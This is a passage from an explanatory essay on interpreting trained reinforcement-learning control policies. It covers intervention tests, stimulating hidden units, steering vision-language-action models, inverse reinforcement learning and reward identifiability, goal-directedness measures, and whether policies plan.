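Almost any large change can make a walking body fall, so a fall confirms a rule only if the rule predicted something more specific than failure. Researchers should state the direction and size of the expected effect before the test. For example, Yasui and colleagues' explanation of HalfCheetah could become the prediction that raising the pitch-velocity reading by one standard deviation during phase 5 will increase the share of steps that lead to phase 6 from 45% to at least 70%. If the share doesn't change or the cheetah falls, the prediction has failed.

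Knowledge from outside the policy can supply predictions. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a simulated rat's controller, structured like the circuits that rats use for locomotion. Removing particular cell types from the controller reproduced known changes in gait. Gradually weakening them gave further predictions that animal experiments could test.

A control disturbance helps to rule out falls that come only from unfamiliar states. Suppose a walker falls in 18 of 20 episodes when the command to its left ankle is held at its average. If it also falls in 17 of 20 when other joints get random changes of the same size, the result is weak evidence about the ankle. If it falls in only two, the ankle's commands probably have a special role. The first few commands after the change are also informative, because the body hasn't yet moved far from its usual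 states.

Running more episodes with one policy doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. The legged-robot study tested each retrained policy for 100 episodes in each of 60 conditions. Those 6,000 episodes measure the policy's performance precisely, but the study retrained only one policy for each group of actions, and another training run might have adapted differently. Strategies can also differ between training runs, as the gaits of Mania and colleagues' humanoids did, so an intervention that confirms a rule in one policy may not confirm it in another.

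### Stimulating units inside a network

We can test an interpretation of a network's outputs by changing activity inside the network. If certain hidden units control a robot's turning, changing their activity should make the robot turn. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach from neuroscience, where electrically stimulating a monkey's motor cortex can produce recognisable movements.

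One method first runs a trained policy for five episodes and records every hidden unit along with quantities such as speed and turning rate. It computes how the frequencies in each signal change over time and matches each quantity to the unit with the most similar pattern. The relative timing of the two signals shows whether a positive or negative output should increase the quantity. Finally, the method overwrites the unit's output with a constant and leaves the other weights and units alone.

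This matching can go wrong because many units share the stride's rhythm in a steady gait. The published formula also compares squared amplitudes, so a unit with the right rhythm but twice the amplitude would count as a poor match. Stimulation is therefore needed to test the match.

In Li and colleagues' driving task, policies trained in light traffic had to drive on unfamiliar roads with more cars and obstacles. A PPO policy reached its destination in 75% of episodes alone and in 95% when a person could stimulate selected units, which the person did in only about 2.6 steps per episode. Part of the gain comes from the person's judgement about when to turn or slow down. But people who took over the steering and throttle directly succeeded in 92% of episodes, so stimulating the units evidently gave people effective control of the car.

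Similarly, a four-legged robot trained only to move forward went farther when a person stimulated its units to steer it around obstacles. The distance it covered rose from 6.55 to 16.94, compared with 18.64 for a policy trained on the obstacle course with vision.

In another test, which did not rely on human judgement, a program continuously adjusted one unit according to the error in a robot's heading. The robot followed the desired heading about as precisely as it did when steered by its normal turning command. This is good evidence that the unit affects turning, but weaker evidence that turning is its specific role, because a program that keeps correcting errors could probably steer through any unit that reliably influences direction. Stimulating randomly chosen units equally strongly would help to show whether the role is specific.

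The effects weren't perfectly selective. To make a two-legged robot do a backflip, Li and colleagues had to stimulate three units, matched to height, pitch and knee force. They say this may also make the robot roll sideways, which stimulating another unit can cancel. They usually chose the strength of stimulation by trial and error, so a successful backflip shows what the network can do under the right stimulation but doesn't show what the units do in normal walking.

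If the unit is in the last hidden layer, its output weights already give the effect of stimulating it on the latent action. With weights of 0.3 and −0.1 to two actuators, raising the unit's output from 0.5 to 2.5 adds 0.6 to one latent command and subtracts 0.2 from the other. Making these changes directly to the latent commands would move the body in the same way. Stimulating the unit therefore tests what this combination of commands does, but provides no further evidence about what the unit represents.

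### Steering large robot models

Häon and colleagues grouped units in vision-language-action models by the words most closely associated with them, such as "fast" or "slow". To test whether a group affected the model's behaviour, they set its activity to a constant while the model ran.

A simulation experiment compared "fast" and "slow" groups in OpenVLA on ten tasks with ten runs each. The "fast" groups moved the end of the robot's arm 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised effects ranged from −0.09, which is negligible, to 1.42. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from speeding up and how much from slowing down.

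Tests with a real robot arm suggest that slowing the arm down is easier than speeding it up. Häon and colleagues first trained π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation. Activating "low" units produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" units produced the smallest movements, but activating "high" or "fast" units made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast. Activating randomly chosen units had little effect, and adding words to the instruction had less effect than activating the matching units.

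The height test is the stronger of the two robot tests because the steered model controlled the arm for ten runs. In the speed test, the program calculated the steered actions but carried out only the normal ones, so the test shows what the model would command in situations reached by normal movement, but not how the arm would move if the steering continued. Measuring only height or speed also doesn't show whether steering changes other behaviour. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a "slow" group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a group's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

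*SteerAct* (2026) extends this approach. It cites evidence that single features from sparse autoencoders can steer robots. Its own method selects the feature whose activity over time best separates successful from failed runs, then uses that activity to control the steering. A feature chosen this way may contribute to success or merely respond to it, so evidence that it contributes must come from the steering result.

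*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) provides a clearer example of a control. Steering a navigation model along a direction calculated from its internal activity raised the frequency of reasoning to between 20% and 100%, depending on the setting, while random directions left it between 1.6% and 3%. In real-world trials, an operator applied the steering after the robot had taken a wrong route or got stuck in a loop, and the robot recovered in 59.3% of cases. A random direction would be a useful comparison here too, since almost any disturbance might free a robot from a loop.

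Steering can also show that a concept decoded from a model's activity has no effect on a decision. *CARD* (2026) tested whether vision-language models use their representation of what a person in a scene believes. Steering that representation changed many of the models' answers about the person's beliefs and knowledge, but hardly any of their predictions of what the person intended to do. Those predictions were mixed before the steering, so the models weren't giving the same answer every time. The models answered questions and didn't control robots, but the same result is possible in a controller. A researcher might decode "about to fall" from a controller's hidden activity even though the commands that restore balance don't depend on that representation.

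## Can a goal or an intention be inferred from actions?

An intervention can confirm that a rule drives a policy's behaviour, but it does not show whether the policy pursues a goal. Someone who says that a walking robot "wants to move forward" may mean only that its behaviour moves it forward. They may mean that training selected the behaviour because it had that effect. Or they may mean that the policy somehow represents moving forward and chooses its commands because they lead there.

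A recording is enough to support the claim about effects, but some effects, such as the wear a running robot causes to the floor, are not goals. Supporting the claim about training requires the reward function and preferably the training history, since different rewards can lead to identical commands. The claim about pursuit concerns what the policy would do if its usual commands stopped working, and what inside the network would cause that behavior.

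A policy can produce an effect that helps it earn reward without intending that effect. Gleave and colleagues' blocker was rewarded in training for winning, and it made a runner fall over, but it may have won simply by collapsing into the same effective posture every time. Observers also tend to infer motives too readily from movement. For example, commands near the limits can look like haste or aggression even when an entropy bonus caused them.

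### From actions back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual problem of finding a policy for a given reward. It starts with the actions and searches for a reward that would make them the best choice. Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be recovered from an optimal controller.

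More than one reward always fits a policy, if only because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell (2000) first worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in a problem with finitely many states and actions. They then picked the reward that most clearly separated the observed policy from its alternatives. That is a reasonable way to choose, but the policy may have been trained on a different reward.

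The cart shows how large the tie can be. Suppose a researcher knows that the cart follows u = −x − 2.5v and assumes that this formula minimises some total cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. As long as the motor's limits don't interfere, the formula is optimal for

x² + 2q·xv + 4.25v² + u²

with any q between −2 and 2. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, so 2xv is the rate at which x² changes. Over a trip from x₀ to the target, the term 2q·xv therefore adds up to −q·x₀², whatever the cart does on the way. No command can alter that amount, so the term has no influence on which commands are best. (The limits on q only keep the cost from becoming negative.)

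These costs nevertheless describe very different preferences. The two middle columns leave out the cost of the push, u².

| q | Cost rate when approaching (x = 1, v = −0.5) | Cost rate when retreating (x = 1, v = 0.5) | Total cost of a trip from rest at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.06 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 4.06 | 0.06 | 4.5 |

With q = −2, a cart incurs a large penalty for moving towards the target and almost none for moving away. The best controller still goes straight to the target, because a cart that moves away has further to come back.

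The formula does rule out some costs. If speed carried no penalty and the cost were x² + u², the best controller would be u = −x − 1.41v, so the larger velocity gain, 2.5, suggests a penalty on speed. The controller u = −x − v, which overshoots, is optimal only if the cost rewards speed, as x² − v² + u² does. These inferences assume that the controller is optimal for some cost.

### Which rewards fit the same policy?

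The cart's cross term is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number and is zero at the end of an episode. The added terms cancel from one step to the next. If an episode passes through states with potentials of 5, 7 and 0, and γ is 1, the two steps add 2 and −7. The total is −5, which depends only on the starting state. For the cart, Φ is −q·x².

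How much else remains undetermined depends on how the policy chooses its actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that a policy that always acts optimally determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. A researcher therefore can't tell whether the best action is slightly or much better than the alternatives. If the researcher sees only episodes rather than the whole policy, the reward is also almost unconstrained in states that the policy never visits.

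A policy that takes better actions more often, but not always, reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best action, because its probabilities show how much better those actions are. Two ambiguities remain, one from shaping and the other from moving reward between the possible outcomes of the same action. Suppose a push makes a robot's foot slip half the time. Adding 10 to the reward for slipping and subtracting 10 from the reward for gripping leaves the push's average reward unchanged, so the policy stays the same and its actions can't show whether slipping is good or bad in itself.

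Cao and colleagues give a formula for the rewards that fit such a policy, assuming that it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as SAC aims to do:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ is the weight on the bonus, and T gives the probability of each next state. The function v can be any function of the state, and each choice of v gives a different reward f for the same policy. In a problem with 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy has only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of v, one for each state.

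Both papers prove these results for finite sets of states and actions. Cao and colleagues expect theirs to largely carry over to continuous problems, with some technical care.

### What more environments can settle

Observing behaviour under the same reward but different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that if an agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, observing it under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea with two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics and discount rates.

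Changing the discounting would also help with the cart. If later costs are discounted by the factor e^(−0.1t), the cross term acts like an extra penalty of 0.1q·x², and the best position gain is −0.98 for q = 2 but −0.78 for q = −2. Changing the cart's mass would reveal nothing about q, because 2q·xv still adds up to −q·x₀² for a heavier cart. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states more generally that two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second produces the same new reward.

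A researcher who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them to infer an agent's reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, apart from superficial differences such as every reward being doubled, the number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With ε = 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 raises log(d/ε) by half.

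These results require an agent that acts optimally in every environment, but a trained policy usually has fixed weights. If the cart's mass doubles, the magnitude of the best velocity gain for the original cost rises from 2.5 to 2.87, but the formula still uses 2.5. A researcher who assumed the formula was still optimal would infer that the penalty on speed had fallen from 4.25 to 2.25, even though the controller had not changed.

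That mismatch is evidence against pursuit, because it suggests that the controller applies a fixed rule and doesn't work out how to keep the cost low. The test is fair only if the controller could have detected the extra mass. The formula can't detect it, but a policy with memory could estimate the mass from how the cart responds to its pushes.

This ambiguity also limits how researchers can use an inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a reward may depend on the next state, rewards that fit the data equally well in one environment can differ almost arbitrarily in another, wherever the dynamics of the two environments differ. An inferred goal may therefore reproduce a simulated robot's behaviour perfectly but poorly predict what an agent with that goal would do in the real world.

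### When the agent might be making mistakes

IRL also needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines inference without this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy p(R), and any reward fits that policy if paired with a suitable planner.

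Three of their constructions apply directly to the cart:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces u = −x − 2.5v regardless of the reward.
- Each action earns 1 if it follows the formula and 0 otherwise, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
- Each action earns −1 if it follows the formula and 0 otherwise, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out, even if they seem contrived. All three are about as short to write down as the policy itself, so they are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so "it wants to reach zero and chooses well" is about as simple as "it wants to stay away from zero and always chooses the worst action". The argument depends on measuring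 simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since both descriptions predict the same actions in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a sensible reward or mistake.

Their main concern is human preferences, but researchers know far more about a trained policy than about a person. They usually have the reward function and the training program, and PPO adjusts a policy to raise its return, so the sign-reversed explanation is very implausible as an account of training. These facts don't show that the finished policy contains anything like the reward. Researchers also can't assume that the policy is close to optimal, since HalfCheetah controllers in the experiments described earlier had returns ranging from about 2,400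 to 11,500.

### The case for talking about goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In this approach, which he called the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. The alternative is the physical stance, in which one predicts the system's behavior from its mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

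A thermostat is a harder case. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same actions. The cart's formula is about as short as "it wants to be at zero", but the formula also predicts how fast the cart approaches zero. In both cases, an observer who takes the intentional stance can conclude only that goal language is useful for prediction, not what is inside the system.

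Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. They gave the two explanations equal odds in advance, so that after observing the actions,

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability that a mixture of goal-seeking models gives to the observed actions, and M_device is the same for a mixture of input–output rules. Their test system moved up, down, left or right on a grid with four balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors.

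The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Observed behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
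| Changes balloons midway, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Changes balloons midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows describe the same path, but the conclusion changes because the researchers allowed a different kind of agent. The conclusion also depends on the list of goals. The list contained four balloons and nothing about walls, so the researchers never compared the goal "stay next to the wall" with the rule for turning. The method lets a researcher conclude that one set of models predicts the actions better than another. For a thermostat, where the two descriptions are about equally simple and make the same predictions, the result would depend mostly on how the researcher weighted them in advance.

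### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a more specific question: how much better than chance does a given goal predict the actions? They express the goal as a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a policy π,

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/N)]

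The sum runs over all decisions in an episode, the average is over the situations and actions that π produces, and N is the number of available actions. The model policy π_β favours actions with high expected utility, and β sets how strongly. It chooses at random when β = 0 and always picks the best action when β is very large. Varying β accounts for agents that pursue a goal incompetently.

Suppose a mouse must go left or right to find cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, the best model also assigns that direction a probability of 80%. The model's average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

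A thermostat can match the perfect mouse's score of 0.69 per decision. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the utility is 1 for the correct heater setting and 0 for the wrong one. A working thermostat scores 0.69, and one stuck on "heat" scores 0. One with its wires crossed, which heats only when the room is too warm, also scores 0.69, because MEG gives the same credit for reliably achieving the worst outcome as for the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this. A high score therefore shows that the utility function predicts the actions well in the observed situations, but not that the system represents that function.

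The score also depends on which variables the researcher considers. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, just as the cart trivially maximizes a reward for following its own formula. A researcher can avoid this by using MEG to score only the results of actions. But suppose the cart rings a bell when it stops at zero, and its commands can affect the bell only through its position. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that the cart scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards its position as towards the bell, even if someone built it to ring the bell. To tell the two goals apart, a researcher would have to disconnect or move the bell.

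Their experiments show another way to infer the wrong goal. In a small grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and computed optimal policies for each version. The policies' scores for the actual reward fell as the task became easier, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. But when they also searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, that score stayed high. The policies went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted their moves better than the actual reward did.

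MEG assumes a finite number of actions, so continuous motor commands must first be divided into bins. The maximum score per decision is the natural log of the number of bins, which is 2.40 for 11 bins and 4.62 for 101. Scores for continuous policies are therefore comparable only if the bins are the same. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of actions isn't enough.

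### Twenty objectives for a fruit fly

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026) tested whether behaviour can reveal the objective behind it. The researchers trained a policy for a simulated fruit fly on each of 20 objectives that need no external reward, such as seeking novel sensations, reducing prediction errors or gaining influence over what happens next. They then compared the policies with nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark.

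Every 100 milliseconds, each policy chose one of seven ready-made behaviours, including walking forward, turning and grooming. A fixed controller moved the joints, so the study covers how policies choose among discrete behaviours, not how they learn joint commands.

One measure was turning bias, the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns. A policy trained to seek novelty came close to the flies' average bias, but so did networks with random weights, so the average alone could not distinguish a novelty-seeking goal from no training at all. Nine of the 20 policies never turned or turned in only one direction, and this behaviour ruled them out as candidates.

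The variation between flies was more informative. The policy that came closest used DIAYN, a method that gives the network a "skill" number as an extra input and rewards it if an observer could guess the number from the fly's sensations. Each half-hour run used a different skill. The policy's turning biases were widely spread, which is perhaps unsurprising because training rewards skills for being distinguishable. Changing the skill between runs doesn't explain the spread on its own, since an untrained version with the same schedule had a much narrower spread, as did another trained method.

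The researchers also tried to predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance. For the flies, activity in one brain region predicted the direction with 66.5% accuracy, and recent movement alone with 60.5%. For the DIAYN policy, the figures were 82.1% for internal activity and 74.7% for movement. In both cases, internal activity was about 1.1 times as accurate as movement. For another policy, movement alone predicted turns with 92.2% accuracy, so predictable behaviour isn't a sign of fly-like internal activity. The researchers tried seven sets of internal signals for each policy, which gave the policies more chances of a good match than the flies had.

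DIAYN is the best of the 20 candidates on these measures. Even a perfect match would show only that optimising DIAYN's objective can produce fly-like behaviour and activity, not that a fly or the trained network represents that objective.

### Cheese or corner?

Different objectives led to similar averages in the fly study, but a single training reward can also fit several goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner required almost the same moves. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

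The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a junction. They predicted which route the policy would take from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, and the length of the path from the junction to the cheese. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The policy was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance from the junction was short, even after allowing for the length of the path.

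Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals depending on the context. Its choices alone would fit a simpler description equally well, such as "move up and right, but turn towards any cheese nearby". But they also looked inside the network and found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

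They could also redirect the policy by raising one of 32,768 activations, after which it often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. This is much better evidence of pursuit than the path alone, because the network represents a location and changing that representation changes a whole sequence of moves. But the control was only partial, since it worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing the channels.

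The policy makes discrete moves, but the same test would suit a walking robot. Researchers could train the robot with the target always at the north end of a room, then move the target elsewhere. If the robot still went north, its high return in training would be poor evidence that it had been pursuing the target.

### Plans and reflexes

An intention usually involves more than a goal, because someone who intends to do something has already decided on a later action. To attribute an intention to a policy, a researcher would need evidence of an internal state that fixes later actions in advance.

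Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, claim to have found something similar, which they call implicit planning. Their agent has a memory and makes discrete moves in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid where it must find food and water and avoid predators. It first explores in loops that return to the starting point, then moves mostly between food patches it has already found, preferring those that it visited recently or that yielded a lot of food. The researchers could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy from its internal activity, although its training had included no planning objective.

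Predictability alone is weak evidence of a plan. If the cart is at rest at x = 1, anyone who knows the formula can predict that it will be at x ≈ 0.18 after four time units, but the controller computes only the current push. An agent with regular habits could be just as predictable. Training also explicitly rewarded the foraging agent for tracking its position, so its memory contains a good starting point for such predictions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that planning is hard to distinguish from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone. A stronger test would change the agent's internal activity to a pattern that predicts a different destination, then check whether the agent goes there.

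An informal attempt to redirect an agent in this way in Craftax, the game on which ForageWorld is based, found little sign of planning. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, and its actions were also discrete. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could predict its next achievement or the next item it would collect, but classifiers trained only on its observations did about as well. Pushing the activity in the directions the classifiers had learned didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

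Changing the agent's weights worked better. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. They interpreted these weights as goal-specific reflexes that make certain actions more likely under the right conditions, and found no general planning mechanism that they could direct toward an arbitrary goal.
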